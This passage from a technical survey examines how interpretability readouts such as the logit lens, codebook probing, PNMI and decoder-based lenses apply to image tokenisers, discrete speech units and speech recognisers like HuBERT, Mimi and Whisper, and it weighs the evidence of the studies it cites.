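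Near-duplicate codes can make a ranked list misleading. Suppose twelve versions of a grass texture each have a probability of 5%, and one sky code has 8%. The sky code comes first, although the model gives grass a total of 60%. Summing the probabilities within Hu and colleagues' groups would correct the ranking, but someone would still have to name the groups.

The codes that produced a picture cannot be reliably recovered from it. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that encoding a generated picture again often gives a different sequence. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) notes a milder form of this in text, where a model may write the tokens A and B but the tokeniser would use the single token AB. The text keeps its meaning because both versions spell the same string, whereas two code sequences for a picture have no shared spelling.

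### Single codes and whole grids

There is little evidence that individual codes capture higher-level semantics, although *Muse* (2023), a paper on an image generator, describes VQGAN codes as doing so. In *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), Chan, Corona and colleagues took pictures labelled with objects, parts and smaller sub-parts, and assigned each code its most likely label. Across five tokenisers, these labels were right only 2.3 to 4.4% of the time for whole objects, 4.2 to 7.0% for parts and 1.5 to 3.7% for sub-parts.

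Chan and colleagues conclude that codes mostly represent parts. But on their other measure, knowing the code reduced uncertainty about parts less than it did for wholes or sub-parts in all five tokenisers. The labels also apply to whole pictures, so a code from the background is counted with the label "wing" even if it never appears on a bird. The results are good evidence that codes don't represent objects, but weak evidence about what they represent instead.

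Codes also differ from words in that they all occur about equally often. Chan and colleagues found that a standard compression method that gives frequent items shorter labels therefore saved only 3% on image codes, compared with 35% on text. They also found that almost every code appears within the first 100 pictures, whereas new words keep turning up in captions. This is partly because pictures contain many more codes than captions contain words. A hundred Chameleon pictures contain 102,400 codes, enough to use each of the 8,192 entries in Chameleon's codebook twelve times, while a hundred captions might contain a thousand words.

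No single code identifies the class of a picture, but the whole grid of codes is much more informative. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the code vectors of generated pictures. It picked the correct class out of 1,000 ImageNet classes 53% of the time. Ordinary classifiers given the pictures themselves scored 56 to 59%, so the codes contain most of the information about the class.

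Yang and colleagues then looked for the codes that most affected their classifier. In pictures that a small version of DALL-E drew for "A doctor in the hospital", codes associated with white doctors appeared 8.55 times per picture and those associated with black doctors 2.32 times. This matches the pictures, which consistently showed white men. But the labels came from the researchers' prompts, and some of the codes might also fit pale walls or coats, so the ratio is a rough measure of bias.

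### Where the object's name might be readable

In models trained from the start on both text and image codes, the marker that ends the image may be a better place to look for words than the patches. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, found that the states of image and text positions in Chameleon are nearly perpendicular at every layer. They also measured the share of a state's 30 nearest neighbours that came from pictures of the same animal. At image positions, this share declined after about layer 10. At the end-of-image marker, it rose above 40% in the smaller Chameleon and above 25% in Emu3, compared with 1% by chance.

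Blocking the text's access to the end-of-image marker sharply reduced performance on captions and questions, and editing the marker's state changed what the model wrote about the picture. But LLaVA keeps object information spread across its image patches, which agrees with the experiments of Neo and colleagues. A plausible reason for the difference is that late layers in Chameleon and Emu3 must use the image positions to predict the next image code. The token after the end-of-image marker can be a word, so a logit lens restricted to words is better justified at that marker.

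There is also some evidence that Chameleon uses the general difference between words and codes. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average input vector of Chameleon's image codes from that of its text tokens. Removing the resulting direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logical expressions by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. But the equivalent direction in Emu3 had no useful effect, and the researchers had to derive one from internal states. Because the Chameleon direction uses an average over thousands of codes, it also can't show that the model reasons with any particular code.

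*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) introduces the V-Lens, which reads states through image codes without ranking the codes. Given the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", a researcher takes the state at "animal", adjusts its average and spread to suit another layer, and inserts it in place of "thing" in "a photo of a thing". The model then generates an image of an elephant. The method works on several kinds of generator, including Liquid and Janus-Pro, which generate image codes one at a time.

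For words with two meanings, such as "seal" (the animal or the wax stamp), the V-Lens drew both meanings correctly for 12 of 20 words in Liquid and 11.5 of 20 in Janus-Pro, averaged over two word orders. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, it showed the right object at least two thirds of the time in Liquid and four other models. The logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens had the object's name in their top ten for at most four questions per model.

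That gap may exaggerate the V-Lens's advantage. Liquid receives the inserted state at layer 6 of 28, where word lenses tend to be weak, and the remaining layers can keep processing it while the model generates the image. If the state contained only "biggest land animal", those layers might still produce a picture of an elephant. The image codes also don't name the concept, so Braun and colleagues had three vision-language models identify each picture in words.

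### Giving codes a meaning

*Beyond Text* (2024) uses a language model's vocabulary as the codebook, with CLIP text embeddings as the vectors, so every code already has a name. A frozen language model can then process an image as a sequence of its own tokens. The names don't necessarily describe the image accurately, because the quantiser picks the entry nearest to each patch, which could be "tax" for a patch of gravel.

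*V2Flow* (2025) is less strict. It first represents each patch as a weighted mixture of all the vectors in a language model's vocabulary, then replaces the mixture with the nearest entry in a separate visual codebook. As with any mixture of token vectors, different sets of weights can produce the same vector.

Other methods keep an ordinary codebook and change the training. LG-VQ trains it with text, so that similarities between codes follow the similarities between the corresponding words. On bird photographs, the average squared difference between the two sets of similarities fell from 0.64 to 0.04. *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (2024) trains a codebook to reproduce the features of an image-understanding model. In a plot of four categories, its codes grouped by category, while VQGAN's codes were shared across categories. *Augmenting Vision Language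 Pretraining by Learning Codebook with Visual Semantics* (2022) shows eight randomly chosen codes from a similar codebook, and the patches assigned to each code share a visible pattern. Four categories and eight codes are too few to establish how many codes are readable.

In a better-controlled comparison, Li and colleagues trained the UniTok tokeniser with and without an extra loss that matches pictures to captions, then trained the same language model on each set of codes.

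| Measure | Without caption matching | With caption matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (rFID, lower is better) | 1.86 | 2.23 |
| Loss when predicting codes from captions | 6.264 | 5.848 |
| Loss when predicting captions from codes | 1.670 | 1.655 |
| Accuracy on questions about pictures | 57.2% | 61.3% |

The copies became worse, but the codes became more useful for language. Caption prediction improved mostly on names of objects, and much less on colours and other words. Individual codes also became more closely associated with object words. Such an association is still much weaker than a name, because a code that appears twice as often as usual in pictures of dogs could still occur mostly in other pictures.

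SemHiTok avoids part of the trade-off by using two levels of code. The first carries meaning, and the second adds pixel detail within the group that the first selects. The semantic codes alone reduced the variation among patches by 5.2%, less than VQGAN's 9.5%, but the two levels together reduced it by 13.7%. A researcher could read only the first level and leave the second for the decoder to use.

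### Codebooks inside a language model

*Codebook Features* (2023) uses codebooks to make the internal states of language models easier to understand and control. During a run, the method replaces a layer's output with a sum of a few vectors from a learned codebook:

$$\hat a = \sum_{k \in S} c_k$$

S is the small set of active codes. The codebooks sit either after the feed-forward blocks or at each attention head, before the result enters the residual stream. The residual stream can still take a great many values.

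With 1,000 codes and two active at a time, a block has 499,500 possible outputs, and a researcher can look up every text in which a given code was active. Unlike with a sparse autoencoder, the model computes with the codes themselves, so the active codes completely describe the block's output. Any information the codes can't represent is lost, which can make the model less accurate.

The codes are still numbers, but a researcher can multiply those from feed-forward blocks by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to see which words they promote, as Geva and colleagues did with value vectors.

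## Discrete speech units as a readout for audio models

Image codes are hard to name partly because there is no agreed list of the parts of a picture, but there is an agreed list of the sounds in speech. Linguists divide words into *phones*, individual sounds such as /s/ or /a/, so a researcher can check how closely a learned code matches a phone. Speech researchers call these codes units. Each unit is a number that stands for a short stretch of audio, and models learn the units without transcripts.

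### Clusters, codebooks and residuals

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) introduced an encoder that gets its units by clustering. The researchers first described each 20-millisecond frame of a recording by 39 numbers that summarise its frequencies, then sorted the frames into 100 groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns every frame to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats until the centres stop moving (*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, 2025). Each frame's unit is the number assigned to its nearest centre.

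Hsu and colleagues then hid stretches of at least ten frames and trained HuBERT, a transformer, to predict the units of the hidden frames. The trained model's states distinguished speech sounds much better than the original 39 numbers. They therefore clustered the states at layer 6 into 500 new units and trained a second model to predict those. Most researchers who use HuBERT units today cluster the finished model's states again and choose their own number of clusters.

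wav2vec 2.0, a slightly older encoder, learns its codes during training. A convolutional network turns each frame into a vector, and a quantiser replaces the vector with two codebook entries, one from each of two codebooks. The transformer then learns to pick out the right entries for a hidden frame from among wrong ones. *Unsupervised Data Selection via Discrete Speech Representation for ASR* (2022) points out that the quantiser comes before the transformer, so the codes may reflect pitch and background noise. They describe what the transformer has to work with more than what it computes.

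Neural codecs such as EnCodec and Mimi compress audio and learn to reproduce the sound itself. They use several codebooks in a row, each encoding what the previous one left over. If h is the encoder's vector, $r_0 = h$, and $c^{(m)}_j$ is entry j of codebook m, then

$$k_m = \arg\min_j \lVert r_{m-1} - c^{(m)}_j \rVert, \qquad r_m = r_{m-1} - c^{(m)}_{k_m}.$$

The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. In the earlier example, the image quantiser replaced the vector (0.8, 0.6) with (1, 1), leaving a remainder of (−0.2, −0.4). If a second codebook contains (−0.25, −0.5), the two entries add up to (0.75, 0.5) and the squared error falls from 0.2 to 0.0125. An entry in a later codebook is only a correction, and the same correction can follow many different first entries.

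| Source of units | Frames per second | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT states with k-means | 50 | Chosen by the researcher, often 50 to 2,000 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 50 | 2 codebooks of 320 |
| EnCodec (24 kHz version) | 75 | Up to 32 codebooks of 1,024 |
| Mimi | 12.5 | 8 codebooks of 2,048 |

Mimi differs from this scheme in its first codebook, which is separate from the residual chain formed by the other seven. That codebook is trained to match the states of WavLM, an encoder similar to HuBERT.

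### Counting which phones a unit covers

To find out what a unit stands for, researchers take recordings with known transcripts and use a program called a forced aligner to mark where each phone starts and ends. They then count how often each unit z coincides with each phone y. Hsu and colleagues summarise the counts in two main ways:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_z p(z)\,\max_y p(y \mid z), \qquad \text{PNMI} = \frac{I(y;z)}{H(y)} = 1 - \frac{H(y\mid z)}{H(y)}$$

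Purity is the share of frames labelled correctly if each unit is assigned its most common phone. PNMI, or phone-normalised mutual information, is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that knowing the unit removes.

Suppose unit A covers 80 frames of /s/ and 20 of /z/, while unit B covers 50 frames of /a/ and 50 of /e/. Labelling A as /s/ and B as /a/ gets 130 of 200 frames right, a purity of 0.65. Without knowing the unit, the phone probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, which give an entropy of 1.86 bits. Knowing the unit reduces this to 0.72 bits for A and 1 bit for B, or 0.86 on average. The mutual information is the difference, 1.0 bit, which comes from the units separating consonants from vowels perfectly. Dividing it by the original 1.86 bits gives a PNMI of 0.54.

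Hsu and colleagues warn against comparing purity across different numbers of units, because giving every frame its own unit would make purity 100%. PNMI would also reach its maximum. Their third measure, cluster purity, guards against this by measuring the share of each phone's frames that fall into that phone's most common unit. It is 1 in the example, since no phone is split, but would drop to 0.02 if each of the 200 frames had its own unit.

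With 100 clusters, the original 39 numbers gave a PNMI of about 0.25, and HuBERT's layer-6 states gave 0.58. With 500 clusters, the layer-6 figure rose to 0.69. Nearly 9,000 labels from a system trained on transcripts reached 0.81.

The best layer depends on the model's training. In the second HuBERT model, the match with phones generally improved with depth. In the first, the match peaked around layer 6 and fell sharply in the last few layers. Hsu and colleagues suspect that those layers were learning to reproduce the poor units the model was trained to predict.

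How useful units are also depends on more than how well they match phones. *SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders at 256 units each. Clusters from HuBERT and from the paper's own encoder, also called SpidR, had almost the same PNMI (0.637 and 0.636). Yet a language model trained on SpidR's units scored real words above invented ones 71.9% of the time, compared with 65.5% for HuBERT's. Across models and layers, PNMI and a related measure still predicted such scores well. Going from 50 SpidR units to 500 raised accuracy on the word test from 68.5% to 70.9%, but lowered accuracy on grammar from 61.2% to 57.1%.

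### Pieces of phones, in context

The average phone lasts about 65 milliseconds, according to *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), so it spans roughly three HuBERT frames and can pass through several units. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023) concludes that units are events smaller than a phoneme, and finds that vowels spread over more units than consonants. Poli and colleagues compare units to the "contextual phone states" of older speech recognisers, such as the middle part of an /s/ that comes before an /u/. Adding clusters makes the division finer, and in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) it gave each phoneme a more specific set of units without scattering it across unrelated ones.

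Much of this dependence on context comes from the states themselves. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* that a single frame holds information about the previous, current and next phones. Each position has its own set of directions, roughly perpendicular to those of the other positions, so the model can represent "this sound is voiced" separately from "the previous sound was voiced". A linear probe can read one position and ignore the rest, but k-means measures the distance between whole states, so two identical /s/ sounds may land in different clusters because of the vowels that follow them.

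In *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) measured how codes in Mimi's first codebook correspond to phones, using two English sentences read by 58 and 55 speakers. Within a sentence, a code's most common phone accounted for 89% of its uses on average, but each phone was spread over the equivalent of about six equally common codes. The phone-normalized mutual information (PNMI) was 0.84 for both sentences, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 when they shuffled the codes.

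That 0.84 isn't comparable with HuBERT's 0.69, because a phone occurs in only a few contexts within one sentence, so a code specific to "/g/ in *greasy*" will look like a code for /g/ in general. The researchers also compared the two sentences, using a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 0.69. The codes for the same phone differed by 0.61 on average, against 0.14 when the sentences' codes were randomly mixed. For several phones, including /g/ and /s/, the sentences had practically no codes in common. A dictionary of codes compiled from one sentence would be nearly useless for reading the other.

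Mimi's other seven codebooks had PNMI values between 0.56 and 0.67, which Saloev and colleagues take as evidence that phonetic information is spread through the whole hierarchy. Mimi's design makes this likely, since the second codebook doesn't start from the first one's residual. But they give shuffled baselines only for the first codebook. A code that occurs once in the data always matches its phone perfectly, so codebooks with many rare codes would score well even if they had nothing to do with phones.

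### Lost tone and misleading names

In Mandarin and Yorùbá, the pitch of a syllable can distinguish one word from another. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) trained classifiers to identify vowels and their tones from the states of HuBERT-type encoders, and then from the vectors of the units that replaced those states. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

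| Representation | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original states | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| K-means, 500 clusters | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Four residual codebooks of 125 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 50 clusters for phones, then 450 for the remainder | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

K-means places its centres to reduce squared distance as much as possible. If two vowels lie 20 apart along one direction and two tones lie 2 apart along another, splitting by vowel removes a hundred times as much error as splitting by tone, and extra clusters will go to other large differences before tone. This would explain why increasing the number of clusters from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the Mandarin tone score only from 0.80 to 0.87. The method in the last row first subtracts the average state of each phone group, so tone makes up more of the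 remaining variation.

Osakuade and King expect other features of prosody, such as emphasis and rhythm, to degrade in the same way, though they tested only tone. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) notes that some studies find prosody in the units and others don't, and attributes the disagreement to their reliance on tasks whose results also depend on the training data and the decoder.

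Clustering is also a poor way to remove a speaker's identity. *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (2024) found information about both speakers and phones in HuBERT's units and in what k-means discarded. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026), information about phones and speakers occupied separate subspaces at every layer of HuBERT, and removing one left the other intact. A researcher with the full state can therefore remove the speaker information and keep the phone information, but can't do this with only a unit number.

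Papers usually call units from encoders like HuBERT *semantic tokens* and those from ordinary codecs *acoustic tokens*. The first name is misleading, and "phonetic tokens" would be a better one. As Saloev and colleagues explain, "semantic" means that the units stay fairly stable when the acoustics change and are easier for a language model to predict, not that they represent the meanings of words. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) compared word pairs in four codecs, including Mimi, and found much more phonetic than semantic information in all of them.

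HuBERT's states encode more than phonetics. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* removed information about phonemes and sequences of up to three phonemes, and the later layers still predicted which word was being spoken. A vocabulary of units that each cover 20 milliseconds has no entry for a word, so a list of the best-matching units would not show this word-level information.

### Scoring hidden states against units

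HuBERT has everything a lens over units needs. After the last layer, it multiplies the state $o_t$ by a matrix A and compares the result with a learned vector $e_c$ for every unit:

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{\cos(A o_t,\, e_c)/0.1}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\cos(A o_t,\, e_{c'})/0.1}}$$

Replacing $o_t$ with an earlier layer's state would give a direct counterpart of the logit lens. No published study seems to have done this, and the readings would need careful interpretation. Training scores HuBERT only on hidden frames, so the model has never had to predict units for an ordinary recording, where no frames are hidden. Image patches in a vision-language model have a similar problem. The units are also clusters of an earlier model's states, so a reading indicates how that weaker model would have grouped the sound. In the base model, A also reduces 768 numbers to 256, so changes to the state along at least 512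 dimensions have no effect on any score.

SpidR has a readout at each of its last eight layers, where Poli and colleagues attached a prediction head with its own list of 256 units. For a masked frame, the head at layer 6 predicts which unit a slowly updated copy of the model, which receives the whole recording, would assign at its own layer 6. The head resembles a tuned lens, but it shapes the model during training and predicts the content of the same layer instead of the final output. It is therefore less likely to show information that the model has not yet computed at that layer. However, unit 40 at layer 6 has no fixed relation to unit 40 at layer 9, so a researcher can't follow one unit through the layers as one can follow the token "spider" in a language model.

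Spoken language models predict the next speech unit, much as text models predict the next token. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026), Sternberg, Maimon and Adi applied the logit lens to models whose vocabulary contains both speech units and text tokens. The models learn from sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence, and they never have to transcribe speech.

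In a model built from Llama 3.2, speech units held most of the probability at speech positions in roughly the first two layers and the last two or three, while text tokens held most of it in the layers between. The text vocabulary is much larger, but the pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the 200 most probable tokens. On short synthesised prompts, the word being spoken reached the top ten at some layer and position in 62% of cases. At the end of prompts such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the unspoken answer did so in 42%. Checking many layers and positions gives any word many chances to reach the top ten, but other words of similar frequency did so far less often. Some of the wrong words sounded like the speech, such as "line" for "lime", or "pack" partway through "Pakistan".

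Sternberg and colleagues then varied the training of the same 3-billion-parameter model:

| Started from a text model | Share of training tokens from mixed sequences | Spoken word in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/3 | 49% |
| Yes | 2/3 | 49% |
| Yes | 5/6 | 3% |
| Yes | None, speech and text kept separate | 4% |
| No | 1/3 | 2% |

So the words appear when a model has already been trained on text and has learned to connect it with speech. The drop at five sixths is odd, because that model was trained on the most mixed sequences. This comparison used only the logit lens, so the model's internal states may still encode the words along directions that the output matrix doesn't read. A probe on that model could test whether they do.

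These models have speech units in their output vocabulary, yet their middle layers are easier to read with words. This looks like the English words found in the middle layers of multilingual models, and it is similarly unclear whether the model uses them. Models that showed more spoken words also did better on simple facts (a rank correlation of 0.70), but Sternberg and colleagues did not change the states to test the connection. One could test it by swapping the text direction for "France" with the one for "Italy" while the model listens to a question about France's capital, and checking whether it answers "Rome" in speech. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applies the logit lens to PersonaPlex, a model that can listen and speak at once, to compare its predictions as listener and as speaker.

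### Changing codes and changing directions

Saloev and colleagues replaced codes in Mimi's first codebook with a constant, decoded the result into sound, and ran a speech recogniser on it. The word error rate was 19% for the original recordings and 49% after Mimi encoded and decoded them with no codes replaced. Replacing one frame's code made no difference, while replacing the code in every frame raised the rate to 70%. These figures are rough because the test used only eight sentences from one speaker. The test shows that the first codebook matters for intelligibility, but not what individual codes mean. One way to test their meaning would be to replace codes associated with /p/ with codes associated with /b/ and check whether listeners hear "bat" for "pat".

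In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with continuous states. They subtracted the average state for unvoiced consonants from the average for voiced ones to get a vector for voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds that distinguishes /b/ from /p/. They added this vector in varying amounts to WavLM's final states and used a separately trained network to turn the states into sound. Acoustic measurements changed steadily with the amount added, for voicing and for seven other features such as nasality and lip rounding.

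Replacing each state with its nearest unit would turn that steady change into a jump from one unit to another. The directions also carry over to sounds that weren't in the model's training data. WavLM was trained only on English, but in recordings of 95 other languages, 93% of the analogies between sounds held, meaning that the calculated vector was closer to the target phone than other phones were. Directions for features like voicing may therefore be a better vocabulary for these states than units are, and phonetics already has names for these features. The experiment doesn't establish that WavLM uses the directions in its own computation, because the researchers edited the states after its last layer, where the edits could affect only their sound generator.

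### Sparse autoencoders on speech encoders

K-means describes each frame with a single entry, which has to represent the phone, its neighbours, the speaker and the background. A sparse autoencoder can give each of these its own entry. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, a speech recogniser. They used about 6,100 features, of which around 50 were active in each frame. Some features responded to things that a list of phones leaves out, such as laughter, whispering or environmental noise.

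Features are no more fixed than clusters, though. Aparin and colleagues trained the same autoencoders from different random starting points and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. They report matches for over half. This holds for HuBERT's late layers, with 4,295 matches at layer 10, but layer 1 had only 419. HuBERT's features also didn't correspond to Whisper's. The researchers had to remove 19 to 27% of the features, well over a thousand, to erase a property such as the speaker's accent or emotion, so these properties are spread across many features.

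Some causal evidence supports the features. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the features that best predicted these mistakes and pushed those features in the opposite direction, which cut false detections by 70% and hardly affected transcription. A unit can only be exchanged for another, so it can't be turned up or down as a feature can.

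Codecs may be harder to decompose with sparse autoencoders. Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec but left it out because its states weren't sparse enough. However, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since used the method on codecs to study accents.

Researchers have to label both units and features. For features, Aparin and colleagues listened to the clips that activated each one most, compared activations with existing labels, and had a captioning model describe the sounds. Researchers usually label a unit by counting the phones it occurs with, so the label depends on the aligner, the recordings and the list of phones. If they count only phones, even a unit that marks a creaky voice will get a phone as its label. A text token such as "spider" already has a spelling, so a reader can identify it without any recordings.

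Units have no names, but they can be played as sound. Spoken language models come with a decoder that turns sequences of units back into audio, so a researcher can listen to what a model predicts over a second or so. This works less well for a lens, which returns a ranked list of alternative units for a single moment. Played alone, each unit would last 20 milliseconds, too short for most people to recognise.

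## Transcription vocabularies as a readout for audio models

Speech recognisers output ordinary text, which doesn't need the labelling that speech units do. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has an encoder that turns a recording into a sequence of states and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time. The decoder works much like a language model, with a residual stream at every text position and an unembedding matrix at the end. The main difference is *cross-attention*, through which each decoder layer takes in the encoder's final states.

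The logit lens therefore works on the decoder unchanged. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) applied it to whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers, and to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. The study used 100 recordings in each of six languages. In both models, the probability of the final output token stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply.

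They also measured the *saturation layer*, the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same through to the output. It tended to come earlier in Whisper than in Qwen2-Audio, although Qwen2-Audio generally gave the chosen token a higher probability. These results are compatible because a token can rank first with a probability of 10% if every other token has less.

Early readings are unreliable even when they give a token high probability. At layer 1, the lens gives Whisper's top token a probability of about 1, and a few layers later every token's probability is close to zero. Whisper has done too little processing by layer 1 to identify a word, so the near-certainty probably comes from applying $W_U$ to a state it doesn't fit.

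### Passing unfinished states to the decoder

The encoder's states are not in the decoder's coordinates, because the decoder has its own residual stream and receives them only through the learned matrices of cross-attention. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, got round this by using the whole decoder as the readout:

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{norm}(\mathrm{Enc}_i(x))\big)$$

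Here $\mathrm{Enc}_i(x)$ is the set of states at all frames after encoder layer i, and norm is the normalisation that the encoder usually applies after its last layer. The method needs no training and returns a complete transcript for each layer instead of a ranked list of tokens for each state.

For a recording of "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy", the 24 encoder layers of whisper-medium gave:

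| Encoder layer | Transcript |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Nothing |
| 8 | "of the world" |
| 9 and 11 | "tornado" |
| 10 | A sentence about new technology |
| 12–13 | Long phrases beginning "i am going to go ahead" |
| 14 | "tony i am glad you are here" |
| 15–19 | The right sentence, with "not news" for "not in use" |
| 20 | The right sentence, with "not used" |
| 21–24 | The right sentence |

Langedijk and colleagues tested 100 recordings in each of nine languages and found a similar progression in most of the recordings. When Whisper translated the same recordings into English instead of transcribing them, usable output appeared at later layers.

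Glazer and colleagues introduced the *Encoder Lens*, which follows the same procedure, and applied it to 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. In whisper-large-v3, the layers up to 22 mostly gave empty text or punctuation. Layers 20 to 27 sometimes gave a fluent sentence that started like the recording and then departed from it. One speaker said "Yes, I need repose" and went on to describe a troubling day, but layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27, the output often repeated itself endlessly. About 60% of the recordings showed such loops, most consistently at layer 30. Only the last two layers gave proper transcripts.

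A usable transcript appears at layer 15 of 24 in whisper-medium's example but typically at layer 31 of 32 in whisper-large-v3. This is probably because the larger model's decoder works less well on states that differ from the final ones, not because the model recognises speech only at the end.

### Text that comes from the decoder

A decoder that has learned to write fluent sentences may write them whatever input it receives. Langedijk and colleagues showed this with a small model that finds truth values to satisfy a logical formula. When they gave its decoder random noise instead of encoder states, it still listed variables and truth values in the correct order. On average, a well-formed answer has a 29% chance of satisfying a formula by luck, and answers decoded from the first two encoder layers were correct no more often.

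A similar caution applies to Qwen2-Audio, whose decoder produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for at least one encoder layer in 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever their language. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised it from a collection of acted speech used in emotion research. Qwen2-Audio's encoder began as a copy of whisper-large-v3's, so the two models' early states may well be similar, even though Whisper's decoder returns nothing for them and Qwen2-Audio's returns a stock sentence.

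Some text from unfinished states reflects the recording. One Spanish recording begins "Todo el día de hoy" ("all day today") and describes horrible thoughts of death. Qwen2-Audio's output was "tudor eliot" at layer 25, a sentence about a photographer called Todd Elmore at layer 27, and "toda la day i'm sad and lonely" at layer 28. The opening sounds clearly came from the encoder, while the photographer's career came from the decoder. The sadness could have come from either. A useful control would give the decoder the same layer's states from another recording and count only the words that change.

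The loops also seem to come from cross-attention, which connects the two networks. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that make Whisper repeat itself in normal use. Replacing the output of cross-attention at decoder layer 23 with its output for a clean recording stopped the repetition in 76% of them, and doing the same at layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Changes to self-attention or the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect. The loops at encoder layers 27 to 30 may therefore occur because cross-attention doesn't work properly on the unfinished states, rather than because those states contain repeated speech.

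A layer can contain information about the words even when its output is empty. Linear probes could already tell some categories of spoken word apart at layers 18 to 21 of Whisper's encoder, where the Encoder Lens returned almost nothing. By the last layer, the probes averaged 85.6% on pairs of categories such as fruits and clothing. Similar sounds may explain part of this, since countries were the easiest category to recognise and many of their names end in "-ia".

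The encoder may also supply words that fit the context better than they fit the sound. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences in which an unlikely word replaced a similar-sounding one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 of them. They then replaced the outputs of individual components with the outputs those components produced for white noise. Replacements in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and replacements in the decoder did so in 126. They conclude that the encoder contains expectations about context. But they tried many components, and the counts seem to include any case in which at least one replacement worked. If the model was already close to outputting "lice", almost any disturbance might have been enough to change the result.

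### Better transcripts from earlier layers

If later encoder layers fit sounds to familiar words, stopping at an earlier one might help with unfamiliar languages. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, using seven languages they describe as unseen in Whisper's training. They chose the best layer between 24 and 32 on one set of recordings and tested it on another.

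Transcribing from an earlier layer lowered the character error rate in five of the seven languages. In Javanese, it fell from 41.3% at the final layer to 36.1% at layer 29. The final layer's transcripts contained many Indonesian words, while those from layer 29 stayed closer to the Javanese sounds. The largest improvement was in Kyrgyz, where the error rate fell from 138.2% to 100.5%. This result is less convincing because an empty transcript scores exactly 100%, so the decoder may just have produced less text.

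These results come from whisper-large-v2. In whisper-large-v3, which has the same number of layers, layer 29 is among the layers where Glazer and colleagues found loops. The depth at which a transcript becomes readable therefore can't be carried over even between two versions of the same model.

### Encoders that output a symbol at every frame

Some recognisers have no separate decoder. In a model trained with *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), the encoder ends in a small output matrix that scores every letter, or every phone, at every frame. It also scores a blank symbol, for frames that add nothing to the transcript. Software takes the symbol chosen at each frame, merges repeats and then deletes blanks, so "c c – a a – t" becomes "cat" (the dashes are blanks). wav2vec 2.0 becomes a recogniser of this kind when researchers fine-tune it on transcribed speech.

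Training doesn't specify which frame should produce which letter. If π is a sequence of one symbol per frame and B is the merging procedure, the probability of a transcript y is the sum over every sequence that produces it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi\,:\,B(\pi)=y}\;\prod_t p_t(\pi_t)$$

For example, suppose there are two frames and the vocabulary contains only "a" and the blank (–). If "a" has a probability of 0.6 at the first frame and 0.5 at the second, the sequences "a a", "a –" and "– a" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. All three produce the transcript "a", which therefore has a probability of 0.8. The empty transcript has a probability of 0.2.

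A logit lens for such a model simply applies the output matrix to a frame's state at an earlier layer. At the last layer, this gives the model's actual scores. Unlike HuBERT, a CTC model learns to score every frame of an ordinary recording. The lens can produce a fluent sentence about a photographer only if the frames themselves support its letters.

The readings would still have problems. CTC models tend to label most frames as blank and give each letter only a frame or two, so the top item would usually be the blank. A letter can also appear somewhat before or after its sound, because the formula rewards any sequence that merges correctly. The vocabulary is also small, so the scores of its 32 symbols can reflect changes along at most 32 of a state's 768 dimensions.

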